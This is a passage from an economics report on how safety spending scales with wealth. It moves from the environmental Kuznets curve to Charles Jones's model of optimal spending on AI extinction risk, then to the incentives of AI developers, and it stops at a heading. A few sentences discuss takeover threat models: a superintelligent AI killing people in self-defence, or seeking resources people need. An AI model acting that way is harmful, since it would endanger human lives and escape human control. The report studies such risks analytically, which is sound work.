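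David Stern has criticised the curve on several other grounds. Air in a city can improve because factories build taller chimneys or move to the countryside, while the country's total emissions keep rising. Both income and emissions tend to grow over time, so statistical tests can easily show a connection between them that isn't real. Some poorer countries have also adopted clean technology and strict standards soon after rich ones did, at much lower incomes than a fixed turning point would suggest.

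The estimated turning point also depends heavily on which countries are included. In *Is There an Environmental Kuznets Curve for Sulfur?* (2001), Stern and Michael Common estimated a turning point for sulphur emissions of about $9,000 per person using rich countries alone. When they included poorer countries, it rose to about $101,000, far above the income of any country in the data.

Even in the early research, the pattern varied with the kind of harm. The World Bank's 1992 report showed unsafe water and poor sanitation declining as soon as incomes rose, smoke and sulphur dioxide rising and then falling, and household waste and carbon dioxide rising throughout. *Stoking the Fires?* (Holtz-Eakin and Selden, 1995) found that carbon dioxide emissions would peak at an income of about $35,000 per person with one equation and above $8 million with another.

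Carbon dioxide is a better guide than smoke to how societies would handle extinction risk. People can see the smoke they breathe, and the city that cleans it up gets most of the benefit. Carbon dioxide is invisible, does most of its damage decades later, and harms people everywhere whichever country emitted it, so each country has a reason to leave the cost of cutting it to others. Existential risk has the same features. It also gives people no chance to learn from a first disaster, whereas London could pass a clean air law after the smog of 1952. The comparison is imperfect because extinction would also kill the people who decided not to pay for safety.

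Annual carbon dioxide emissions have begun to fall in rich countries, but in *When technology goes bad*, Clancy doubts they are falling fast enough to prevent major damage. Much of the gas stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so even falling emissions keep adding to the total. He also thinks the shift towards cleaner energy reflects growing evidence of harm as well as greater wealth.

Falling emissions may not involve much sacrifice either. Once solar power costs less than coal, people will switch to save money. Clancy describes a 2012 model by Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors in which the main obstacle is getting the price that low. Fossil fuels start with the larger market, so inventors improve them first and renewable energy falls further behind. Carbon taxes and research subsidies can reverse this, and they cost less if governments act early. In that model, the switch to renewables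 depends on government policy, and waiting to become richer first widens the gap.

### Research and regulation

Societies can also pursue safety by changing what they invent. Clancy argues that rich countries began a "pivot to safety" in research decades ago. Drugs and medical devices have grown from about 2% of American patents to more than 10%. Many of those patents belong to foreign companies, so the trend isn't only American. According to OECD figures, governments have generally devoted a growing share of their non-military research to health and the environment since 1981, though at different speeds. Clancy also counts the sharp rise in alternative energy research as part of this pivot.

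Patents are a rough measure, as he acknowledges. Companies can patent some kinds of invention more easily than others, and discoveries in biology may have made medical research more productive regardless of how much people valued their lives. An ageing population also creates a larger market for drugs. None of these figures comes with an estimate of the income elasticity.

Regulation is closer to the sacrifice of consumption in the models. American agencies must estimate what major health, safety and environmental rules will cost businesses. Clancy cites a 2023 study in which Singla used software to read these estimates and found that total compliance costs rose from almost nothing in 1970 to $1 trillion in 2018. That would be about 5% of American GDP that year. This is strong evidence that the share rose, because compliance costs grew far faster than the economy. But most major American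 safety agencies date from around 1970, and a total that starts near zero will grow quickly at first whatever the cause.

This spending mainly protects people from dangers that kill them one at a time or in limited numbers. Clancy doubts that humanity has become steadily safer overall. He thinks the danger of nuclear war has receded more because of politics than safety technology, while the danger from engineered viruses seems to have grown.

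### Spending on existential risk

Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk around 2020. That is roughly 0.00014% of world consumption. The United States spent $5.3 trillion on health care in 2024, according to the *NHE Fact Sheet* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, which works out to about $100 million every ten minutes.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's figure greatly understates what society gives up, because it leaves out the consumption people forgo when regulation blocks a dangerous technology. It also leaves out spending that is meant mainly to prevent smaller disasters but reduces existential risk too. For example, a system for detecting new diseases may be worth its cost because of ordinary epidemics and also help to stop one that could end civilisation.

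Both reasons are sound, but they make the total hard to define. If a government would have built the disease detection system anyway, its cost is weak evidence of how much society will pay to avoid extinction. Counting the whole budget would exaggerate the sacrifice, but the system does provide real protection, so it can't be left out entirely. There is also no agreed total for a more recent year. Spending on AI safety has grown since 2020, but AI is only one of the risks the total would have to cover.

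Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the safety share has risen over the long run. They cite the historian Thomas Moynihan, who found that the idea of humanity destroying itself hardly existed 300 years ago, so nobody was spending anything to prevent it. Any spending today is therefore an increase. But people then also had no nuclear weapons or engineered viruses to guard against. Greater wealth, greater danger and better knowledge of the danger would each have raised spending from zero, and we can't tell how much each contributed by comparing only two points in time.

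The record supports the prediction that richer societies spend more on safety, and over the past 70 years it mostly supports a rising share for health and regulation. The evidence that wealth caused the rise is much weaker, because most estimates of income's effect on health spending are too low to explain a rising share. The evidence that danger eventually falls is strongest for smoke, dirty water and early death, where the people who pay for protection soon benefit from it. Rich countries have acted late on global, delayed harms, and their carbon dioxide emissions began to fall only when they were far richer than they had been when they cleaned up their city air.

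## How much would the models have society spend on AI risk?

In Charles Jones's model, the most direct attempt at an answer, the best level of spending on AI risk is usually at least 1% of national income a year, and often much more. Known spending is thousands of times smaller. Jones's estimates combine official values of life, which have some evidence behind them, with guesses about how dangerous AI is and how much spending can reduce that danger.

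### Jones's model

Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks only what society should pay to make it safer. In his model, AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of T years. Until then, people give up a share s of their income each year for safety. Survivors face no further risk from AI and consume everything they earn. The probability of extinction is

δ = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s))

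Here δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, and φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent one year's GDP on safety, and T × s is the number of years' GDP it actually spends. With Jones's baseline values, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

The table lists his assumptions, the ranges he uses in simulations, and the best safety share when only one assumption changes from the baseline.

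| Assumption | Baseline | Range | Best share when it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% | 8.3% at 0.5%; 23.2% at 2% |
| Removable fraction (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% | 5.9% at 20%; 20.8% at 80% |
| Effectiveness (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% | 7.2% at 20%; 12.5% at 80% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | 8.3% at $5 million; 20.2% at $15 million |
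| Years until the risk strikes (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 | 16.9% at 5; 10.2% at 20 |
| Future generations counted | None | None | 29.5% with one |
| Curvature of utility (γ) | 2 | Fixed | – |
| Yearly discount factor | 0.99 | Fixed | – |

In the model's baseline case, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. This removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction.

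Jones's rough calculation, 0.01 × 1% × 180, gave only 1.8%. The full model's equivalent is 0.275 × 0.67% × 103, or about 19% of consumption, which is 16% of income. The difference comes mainly from the first number, the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The rough calculation uses 0.01 as a cautious minimum, but the full model's figure is 0.275 at the best level of spending. The other two numbers are lower in the full model. The remaining risk is 0.67% instead of 1%, and the value of life is about 103 years of consumption instead of 180, because people are ten years older when the danger arrives, discount the future a little and have less to consume in the meantime.

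Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain value at random from its range. The best share averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Most of the ranges are centred on the baseline values, but the average is only about half the baseline result because one or two low draws are often enough to make spending pointless. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 33% is not a measured probability that spending would be wasted.

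All these figures come from the March 2025 draft, and later versions are consistent with them. Jones's slides from August 2025 repeat the 8.3% for a halved risk and the 8.1% average. The abstract of Jones's (2025) chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* still supports spending at least 1% of GDP in most scenarios. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports an average slightly above 8% and puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones ends the August slides by saying that a smaller amount, $100 billion or a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify.

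### When the best amount is zero

Society should spend nothing if even the first dollar of safety spending does less than a dollar's worth of good. Jones shows that this happens approximately when

ξ × T × W < 1

W is the amount, in years of GDP, that people would pay to remove all the removable risk. At the baseline, the removable risk is 0.5% and remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so W is 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, or about 4 without the approximation.

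If spending were a fifth as effective, or could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the left side would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. A starting risk of 0.1% instead of 1% gives 0.3, which is also too low. In this model, then, a risk of extinction can be too small to justify spending.

### Income growth and future generations

AI could make survivors much richer, which would make survival more valuable. Jones leaves this effect out of his baseline and calls the omission conservative. With γ = 2, however, including it makes little difference. If a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption, as the official value of life implies, Americans already have about 82% of the highest well-being the utility function allows. Unlimited wealth after the danger had passed would therefore raise the value of survival by at most 22%, and the best safety share from 15.8% to about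 18%. Longer lives could add more, since the value of extra years isn't subject to the same limit.

A closer match to the Kuznets curve is a society that is already richer when the danger arrives. Suppose income doubles permanently beforehand, while a dollar still buys the same amount of safety. Solving Jones's equation then shows the best share of income to spend rising from 15.8% to about 18% with γ = 2, but falling from 18% to about 15% with γ = 1. The share can move either way because richer people value survival more, but the same share of a larger income also buys more safety and leaves less risk to remove. Spending in dollars rises in both cases.

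The extra wealth may also come too late to pay for safety. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of the "weak links", the steps in production that still need people. But damage to a single weak link can do great harm, so a system that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack a virology laboratory before growth accelerates.

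Concern for future generations changes the recommended spending much more. Jones considers a society that cares about one future generation, which is as large as the present population and whose members have twice as much life ahead of them as people alive today. This triples the value of survival and raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%. In the simulations, the average best share rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the proportion of runs with zero spending falls to 15%.

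If society counted 100 such generations, the same equation would give a best share of about 66%. This illustrates why Shulman and Thornley object to basing policy on the distant future. They argue that a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this. In their view, the interests of people alive today already justify spending much more than governments now do. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

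### Covid-19 and asteroids

Jones supports his large estimates with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people and governments tried to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so giving up a similar share of GDP might be reasonable.

The comparison shows that a rich society can give up several percent of its income when people fear for their lives. It is weaker evidence of how much a society should give up. Jones sees little reason to think that 4% was the best response. In 2020, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a 0.44% risk of death. The 0.3% is also an awkward measure of what the lost output achieved, because 1.3 million Americans died anyway. The benefit depends on how many more would have died without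 the sacrifice.

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier points to another difference between the pandemic and AI risk. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly reduced their own risk, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. A country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, including people in countries that paid nothing.

Chevalier suggests asteroid defence as a closer comparison. By her rough calculation, the United States spent less than $2 billion on it from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. The programme included a mission that changed an asteroid's path in 2022. She guesses that this work halved the risk of an impact that would devastate the country, a reduction of about 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 lives on average. Even at a generous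 estimate of $3 billion in total, each life saved cost about $0.75 million, while Jones values the same remaining years of life at $7.5 million.

If Jones's baseline model used Chevalier's value instead of his, the optimal spending on AI risk would be zero. Her figure depends on a guess about how much the asteroid programme achieved, and she notes that several corrections would raise the figure. It also reflects what governments have done, while Jones calculates what they should do. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans opposed asteroid defence by NASA, so low spending doesn't necessarily mean people care little about extinction. They may find small probabilities hard to judge.

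Chevalier also notes that countries outside the United States and Europe spend almost nothing on asteroid defence. Jones avoids this problem by assuming that everyone pays. If a country with a quarter of the total income acted alone, each 1% of its income would buy only a quarter as much safety. It would do best to spend about 1.5% of its income, rather than 15.8%, even though its citizens faced the same danger.

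### How well does safety spending work?

Nobody has measured how much the risk of an AI catastrophe falls when society spends more to prevent it. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put two question marks over Jones's effectiveness figure of 0.01 when he discussed the paper at a conference. In his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he praises Jones for tackling an important problem with so little data, but questions almost every input.

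The effect of spending on the risk is uncertain, and guesses about it differ widely. In Jones's baseline, spending $400 billion, about 1.3% of a year's American GDP, lowers the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think the same amount, well spent on several kinds of catastrophe, would lower the risk by at least 0.1 points, more than 20 times as much.

The best share to spend on safety is highest when the spending is moderately effective. If each dollar did as much as 20 dollars do in Jones's baseline, the best share would fall from 15.8% to about 3%, because that would already remove 99% of the removable risk. If each dollar did only a tenth as much as in the baseline, the best share would be zero.

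Lashkari also doubts that γ is 2. He cites estimates that the value of life rises by 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%, which would put γ between about 0.3 and 0.8. The value of γ matters less here than in the growth models because Jones sets the value of life directly at $10 million, so γ affects only how painful it is to cut consumption. With γ = 0.5, the best share would be about 19%, slightly more than before.

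The assumed size of the risk is another weak point. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI research association, who complained that many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. Jones's baseline of 1% is also a judgment, though it is well below those medians.

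It is also unclear what society would spend the money on. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would affect AI development itself, so safety spending is hard to separate from a decision to build AI more slowly. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that society won't do this because AI is too valuable. If he is right, safety would mostly mean giving up growth, and there would be little use for a research budget of several percent of GDP.

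Gans also argues that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to kill people in self-defence as long as they found it too useful to threaten. This argument doesn't cover other routes to extinction, such as an AI system seeking resources people need or people using AI to make a weapon, and Gans himself thinks malicious use deserves more attention.

### Whether to build it at all

If spending can't make AI safe enough, society could decide not to build it. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) examines how large a risk would be worth taking. In its main thought experiment, AI might kill everyone, but if it doesn't, it raises economic growth to 10% a year.

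With γ = 1, people would accept a 33% chance of extinction in return for the faster growth. With γ at 2 or 3, they would accept 2% or less, according to Jones's slides. Ordinary growth would bring them close to the ceiling on well-being anyway, so faster growth would mainly get them there sooner.

Medical progress changes this result. If AI also cut death rates in half, people with γ = 3 would accept a 25% risk of extinction, because they value extra years at their high living standards far more than extra consumption. To someone who cares only about their own survival, dying in an AI catastrophe is no worse than dying of cancer, so they would accept one risk to reduce the other. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept less risk of extinction, because it would prevent those generations from existing. Jones describes the results as neither predictions nor recommendations,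 according to Stanford GSB's *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024).

Growiec and Prettner compare a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one where AI takes over economic decisions and consumption grows by 30% a year. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. The planner would build the AI only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%. If the AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner would build it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. The planner would never build the AI if the hazard rate kept rising with the logarithm of consumption.

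These thresholds depend heavily on how much better than death life today is assumed to be. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that they set current consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. With γ = 1.5, a year of life would then be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with about 4.5 years under the official American value of life. The last column below applies their formula with the official value.

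| Curvature of utility | Highest acceptable risk (Growiec and Prettner) | Same formula, official value of life |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 45% | 65% |
| γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| γ = 2 | 0.001% | 10% |

The acceptable risk still falls as γ rises, but a 1% risk no longer justifies refusing to build AI. The near-zero thresholds therefore depend as much on the starting level of consumption as on γ. The figures in the last column count only the loss of discounted future consumption, so they aren't a recommendation to accept a 20% risk.

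Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption society would give up to remove the risk completely. With γ = 1 and a 10% chance of immediate extinction, it would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. Consumption in that scenario grows by 30% a year, so it multiplies by eight in about seven years. Giving up seven-eighths of it is therefore like reaching the same level of consumption seven years later. The 87.5% is the most people would give up for complete safety. The calculation doesn't include how well safety spending works, so it doesn't show the best amount to spend and can't be compared directly with Jones's 15.8%.

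### The gap between the models and actual spending

Growiec and Prettner cite a 2022 article by Hilton, which estimated that the world actually spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It also estimated that in 2022, about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems share human aims. The $50 million is roughly 0.00007% of world consumption and about half of Ord's estimate of spending on all existential risks at around the same time.

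The estimate is six years old, and spending has grown since. But even if it had grown a hundredfold, to $5 billion, it would be a twentieth of the $100 billion that Jones considers easy to justify for the United States alone. One percent of American GDP is more than 6,000 times the 2020 figure. Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that the American government was cutting its spending on AI risk for 2026 while maintaining its budget for asteroid defence.

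Part of the gap arises because the estimate, like Ord's figure, leaves out what people give up when a company delays a dangerous product or regulation slows growth. These losses could be much larger than research budgets. Lashkari puts American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP. If caution had held back investment equal to a tenth of that, the forgone investment would be about $31 billion a year, or 600 times the 2020 estimate. Nobody knows the real figure, and some of what looks like caution may have commercial reasons.

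A large gap doesn't show whether the safety share is rising or falling. If spending did grow from $50 million to $5 billion, its share of the economy rose very quickly, but spending is still far below Jones's target. A society could also spend the right amount while its safety share fell, as in the example above where income doubles and γ is 1.

To measure the trend, economists would need spending totals that count the same things in at least two different years. They would also have to choose what to compare safety spending with. If safety spending grew a hundredfold while investment in AI grew two hundredfold, safety's share of national income would be much larger, but its share of the money going into AI would halve.

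## What do the models predict for a company rather than a society?

A society spends a larger share of its resources on safety as it gets richer because people gain less from each extra dollar of consumption. This reasoning does not automatically apply to a company, because its revenue is not anyone's consumption. A growing AI developer might still spend a larger share on safety for other reasons, such as having more to lose. But competition could push the share down, as could economies of scale, since the same safety research can protect any number of customers.

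### From the planner to the company

A company uses its revenue to pay suppliers and staff, and its owners may have many other sources of income. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats companies as typically risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome. Risk neutrality suits investors who own shares in many companies, because the failure of one barely changes what they can consume. If one of those companies grows tenfold, the investors have little reason to become more cautious about it. Extinction would end their consumption, but how much they would pay to avoid it depends on their total wealth, not on one company's revenue.

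A company that maximises its own value follows a simpler version of Jones's spending condition. Let W be the company's value if no disaster happens, M its safety spending and R its revenue. An extra dollar of safety spending saves −δ′(M) × W on average, and the company should keep spending until that saving falls to one dollar. As a share of revenue, the best amount is

M / R = η × δ × W / R

where η is again the effectiveness of safety spending and δ the remaining risk. The ratio of the company's value to its revenue takes the place of the value of life in years of consumption, but it usually falls as a young company matures. If η is 0.1 and the risk is 1%, a company worth 75 times its revenue should spend 7.5% of revenue on safety. At 10 times revenue, it should spend 1%.

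Economies of scale can lower safety spending's share of revenue further. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that build products on a developer's AI model and pay for extra safety training. Accidents cost them b × N / k^β, where N is the size of the market, b measures how costly accidents are, k is the amount of safety data and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. The best amount of data is proportional to N^(1/(1+β)). With β = 0.5, a tenfold larger market raises safety spending by a factor of only 4.6, so its share of revenue falls by about 54%. As long as these businesses do some safety training themselves, the developer's safety spending doesn't depend on the size of the market.

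Tsoy's model covers ordinary failures, such as toxic output or bad legal advice, not catastrophes. But the same arithmetic applies to any safety research that a company can do once and use everywhere. If every product needs its own safeguards, spending grows in proportion to the company. So the income elasticity of a company's safety spending should be 1 or less, unless there is some further reason for caution.

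### More value to lose

A more valuable company loses more if a disaster destroys it, so it has more reason to spend on safety. If this motive matters, safety spending should follow valuation more closely than revenue, and it should rise after investors decide the company is worth more, even if sales haven't changed. The safety share of revenue rises only if the company's value grows faster than its revenue, or if the risk of disaster or the effectiveness of safety spending increases.

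For disasters short of extinction, a company's incentive to be careful eventually stops rising with its value. Trout considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. A company worth $5 billion can lose only $5 billion, so it has too little reason to be careful. A company worth $20 billion could lose all of its value, but a company worth $500 billion would still lose only $20 billion, apart from any damage to its reputation. Growth beyond $20 billion therefore adds little to the incentive.

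Extinction would destroy any company's entire value, but the company counts only its own loss. Suppose a $1 billion project would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%. A company worth $300 billion would save $300 million on average, so it would reject the project. It would have to be worth $1 trillion to break even. The same project would be worth $3.4 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States if each life is valued at $10 million.

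### Richer founders and staff

Founders and staff do consume, and they can die, so the planner's reasoning applies to them as individuals. Take someone with γ = 2 whose consumption is eight times the level at which life is no better than death. By the earlier formula, they would give up 0.7% of a year's consumption to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing a year of life. If they became ten times richer, they would give up 7.9% to avoid the same risk. If such people control a developer, they might accept slower growth in its value for more safety.

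*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, applies this idea to two teams racing to build powerful AI. It treats each team as a single person and assumes that the loser gets a fixed fraction of the winner's consumption. Richer teams race less because winning adds less to their well-being while the danger stays the same. The outcome can still be much worse than under a planner. In one example, where the loser consumes 30% less than the winner and the leading team has only a small head start, the chance of survival is about 25%, compared with 67% under the planner.

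On this account, safety spending should rise when founders get richer or when staff sell shares. Founders with firm control should be more cautious than managers who answer to outside investors. Spending should also be high from the start at a company like xAI, which the world's richest man backs directly.

The main objection is that leaders may want something other than consumption. Trout notes that industry leaders describe the race in existential terms and argues that their decisions reflect a real belief in those stakes. A founder who believes that a rival would build AI less safely might use extra wealth to race harder. A founder who wants to live longer might also hurry to reach the medical advances discussed in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*. Staff who grow rich can afford to resign over safety, but if the most worried people leave first, the company may become less cautious.

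### Richer customers and stricter regulators

Customers and voters may also demand more safety as they get richer. A developer would then spend more on safety because accidents would cost it more in lost sales or fines. In Tsoy's model, this means a higher b. With β = 0.5, the cost of accidents for a given amount of business would have to rise about 3.2-fold to keep the safety share constant while the market grew tenfold.

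This kind of spending should rise when large customers add safety terms to their contracts or when new rules take effect. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard has no effect if companies already exceed it, and otherwise raises spending. If meeting the standard costs a fixed amount, that cost takes a smaller share of revenue as the company grows.

Customers' incomes grow far too slowly to explain much of a change in safety spending at a fast-growing developer. If incomes rise by 2% a year and demand for safety rises twice as fast, that demand grows by only 4% in a year when the developer's revenue might triple. Regulation can change much faster, but it usually changes because people have learned of a danger, not because they have become richer.

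Customers also pay mainly to avoid failures that affect them. Trout argues that a developer would gain a large advantage over rivals by stopping its models from making up facts, but that work on rare catastrophes is not reliably rewarded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread among many people, delayed or hard to trace. Customer demand could therefore raise total safety spending without raising the part that reduces existential risk.

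### Less pressure for cash

A company that is running out of money may neglect dangers that are unlikely to cause harm soon. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail by earning too little or by causing an expensive accident. If low earnings are the greater threat, the company takes too little care, because each dollar spent on safety brings it closer to bankruptcy. It may take more care than is best for society if accidents are the greater threat.

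Trout also cites studies in which companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. If developers behave similarly, their safety share should follow cash and profit margins rather than revenue, rising after they raise a lot of money or start making a profit. The rise would probably be a one-off recovery, because a company that already has plenty of cash gains little freedom from having more.

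Revenue growth may not relieve the pressure. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was larger than its revenue. Anthropic projected its first quarterly operating profit for the second quarter of 2026, $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic also warned investors that later quarters might not be profitable, because payments for computing power were coming due.

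### Competition and committed revenue

Even a company with plenty of cash may fear falling behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. Each developer considers only its own loss, a third of the total, when it decides how fast to go. In the model, the competing developers get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their combined value.

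Greater wealth alone doesn't slow this race. If the prize and everything else the developers could lose both grew tenfold, the gains and losses from going faster would also grow tenfold, and risk-neutral developers would make the same choices. A larger market could even speed up the race by attracting more competitors, since each developer in Gan's model has a stronger incentive to race when it has more rivals. If one developer slows down on its own, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

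Gan fixes the safety share at 5% of computing power, so the model predicts how fast developers move, not how they divide their budgets. But a developer that fears losing the prize has a reason to move chips from safety to capability research, similar to its reason to speed up. If the prize grows faster than the rest of the developer's business, its safety share could fall as the developer gets richer.

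Contracts for computing power can also absorb new revenue before a company decides how to spend it. Suppose revenue grows from $10 billion to $100 billion, while payments promised to suppliers grow from $8 billion to $95 billion. Uncommitted revenue rises only from $2 billion to $5 billion. If a tenth of that always goes to safety, safety spending grows from $200 million to $500 million but falls from 2% to 0.5% of total revenue.

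This example exaggerates the problem if the company can use the chips it has committed to buy for safety research. In the paper on allocating computing power, Gan quotes Anthropic, which describes its chips as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, customers and internal use. A commitment to buy chips limits the money available for salaries and outside grants, but it doesn't determine how the company uses the chips.

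### Revenue, profit and valuation

Revenue is the money a company takes in from sales, profit is what remains after costs, and valuation is what investors think the company is worth. These measures can give very different impressions of a young developer's wealth. In early 2025, by Trout's figures, investors valued Anthropic at about 30 times its annual revenue, OpenAI at about 75 times and xAI at about 800 times, although all three were spending heavily.

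The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model protects expected future well-being. For a company, the closest match is its valuation, which includes income that investors expect later. A developer that is losing money can therefore have a great deal to protect.

A company can spend its valuation only by selling shares or borrowing, and that valuation can change with interest rates or investors' enthusiasm. Profit is a better guide to whether cash is scarce, but profit growth can't be used to calculate an elasticity while a company is losing money, because a move from a loss to a profit has no meaningful percentage increase.

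Whether a company's commitment to safety appears to grow or shrink can depend on whether its safety spending is compared with revenue, to reflect cash flow, or with valuation, to reflect how much value the company protects. If revenue grows tenfold, valuation threefold and safety spending fourfold, safety spending falls by 60% relative to revenue but rises by a third relative to valuation.

### Measuring the elasticity

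To test the prediction, an observer needs safety spending and a measure of wealth at two dates. The income elasticity of safety spending is then

ln(later safety spending / earlier safety spending) / ln(later wealth / earlier wealth)

If a company's revenue grows tenfold and its safety spending grows fourfold, the elasticity of safety spending with respect to revenue is ln 4 / ln 10, or about 0.6. Safety spending would have to grow more than tenfold for its share of revenue to rise. If we knew only that it grew between fourfold and twelvefold, the elasticity could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.08, and the share could have risen or fallen.

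Revenue is especially misleading for a company that began as a research laboratory. Suppose its revenue grows from $10 million to $10 billion, while its total budget and its safety spending both grow fiftyfold. Safety still gets the same share of the budget, but it falls by 95% as a share of revenue. The budget grew more slowly than revenue because the company was already spending investors' money before it had much to sell.

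The table shows how the choice of denominator changes the result for a hypothetical developer. Its safety spending grows fourfold in dollars. That pays for six times as much computing power for safety, because chips get cheaper, but only 3.6 times as many safety staff, because salaries rise.

| Denominator | Growth of the total | Growth of the safety part | Change in safety share | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
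| Revenue | 10 times | 4 times | −60% | 0.60 |
| Operating cost | 5 times | 4 times | −20% | 0.86 |
| Research spending | 4 times | 4 times | None | 1.00 |
| Computing power | 8 times | 6 times | −25% | 0.86 |
| Staff | 3 times | 3.6 times | +20% | 1.17 |

Measuring safety spending as a share of operating cost suits a developer that spends much more than it earns, because operating cost includes spending funded by investors. Safety's share of research spending better shows how the company balances making AI safer against making it more capable, but research spending leaves out the cost of serving customers. A company could keep safety at 10% of research spending while research shrank as a share of the business.

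Computing power has the same complication. Gan collects estimates that research and development made up about three-quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety had received a constant tenth of that, its share of all computing power would have fallen from 7.5% to 5%. Gan also notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research and sometimes advances capability. Counting staff is easier for outsiders, but it ignores differences in pay and in how much computing power each person uses.

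A developer can also improve safety by working more slowly, which these shares don't fully measure. In Gan's race model, requiring every developer to spend a 25% share on safety reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The shared rule on research speed reduces it to about 4%, even though safety still gets only 5% of computing power.

Safety's share of spending can be calculated with a denominator other than the measure of wealth. For example, an observer could check whether safety's share of operating costs rises as a company's valuation grows. This share is closer to the planner's choice than safety spending divided by valuation, because operating costs represent resources the company used that year.

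### When a low share still fits the model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner spends nothing on safety until the benefits outweigh the cost, so a developer with a low, flat safety share might be at that early stage. Its current safety budget could pay for work that customers reward, such as making a chatbot reliable, and grow in line with sales. In that case, it would be spending nothing extra to prevent a catastrophe, and its safety share might still rise later.

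Unless an observer says in advance when this stage should end, no record could count against the prediction. The earlier example gives one possible threshold. A developer that put the risk of extinction at 10% and was worth more than $1 trillion should pay for the $1 billion project. If it refused, it would be spending too little even to protect its own value.

The strongest evidence against the prediction would be several companies where the share of spending that went to safety stayed flat or fell through several large increases in valuation. The danger would have to be at least as great as before, and safety spending would have to remain effective. Otherwise, a company might reasonably spend a smaller share.

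A falling safety share can also be part of a good plan. In Gan's model of a single regulated developer, the best plan that takes computing power only from customers starts with more than a third of it in safety and gradually lowers the share to 5%, because safety knowledge accumulates. With a limited sacrifice by customers, this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 51%, while the best constant share cuts it to 58%. The result doesn't justify a low share for a developer that never had a high one.

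If an AI developer spends a larger share of its budget on safety as it grows richer, wealth isn't necessarily the cause, because its AI may also have become more capable and therefore more dangerous. It would help to compare developers with similarly capable models but very different wealth, such as a large technology company and a startup. If wealth makes companies more cautious, the richer one should spend a larger share on safety even though the danger is about the same.

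## Have developers' safety budgets kept pace with revenues and valuations?

No yearly safety budget is known for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so outsiders cannot calculate the income elasticity of their safety spending. Their revenues and valuations are much better documented. Since the end of 2023, annual revenue has grown about 25-fold at OpenAI and several-hundredfold at Anthropic. Safety spending would have had to grow as fast to remain the same share of each company's revenue. The few available figures suggest that Anthropic's spending on computing power for safety has grown more slowly than its revenue, but they do not show whether safety's share of the company's total spending has risen or fallen.

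### Revenues, valuations and costs

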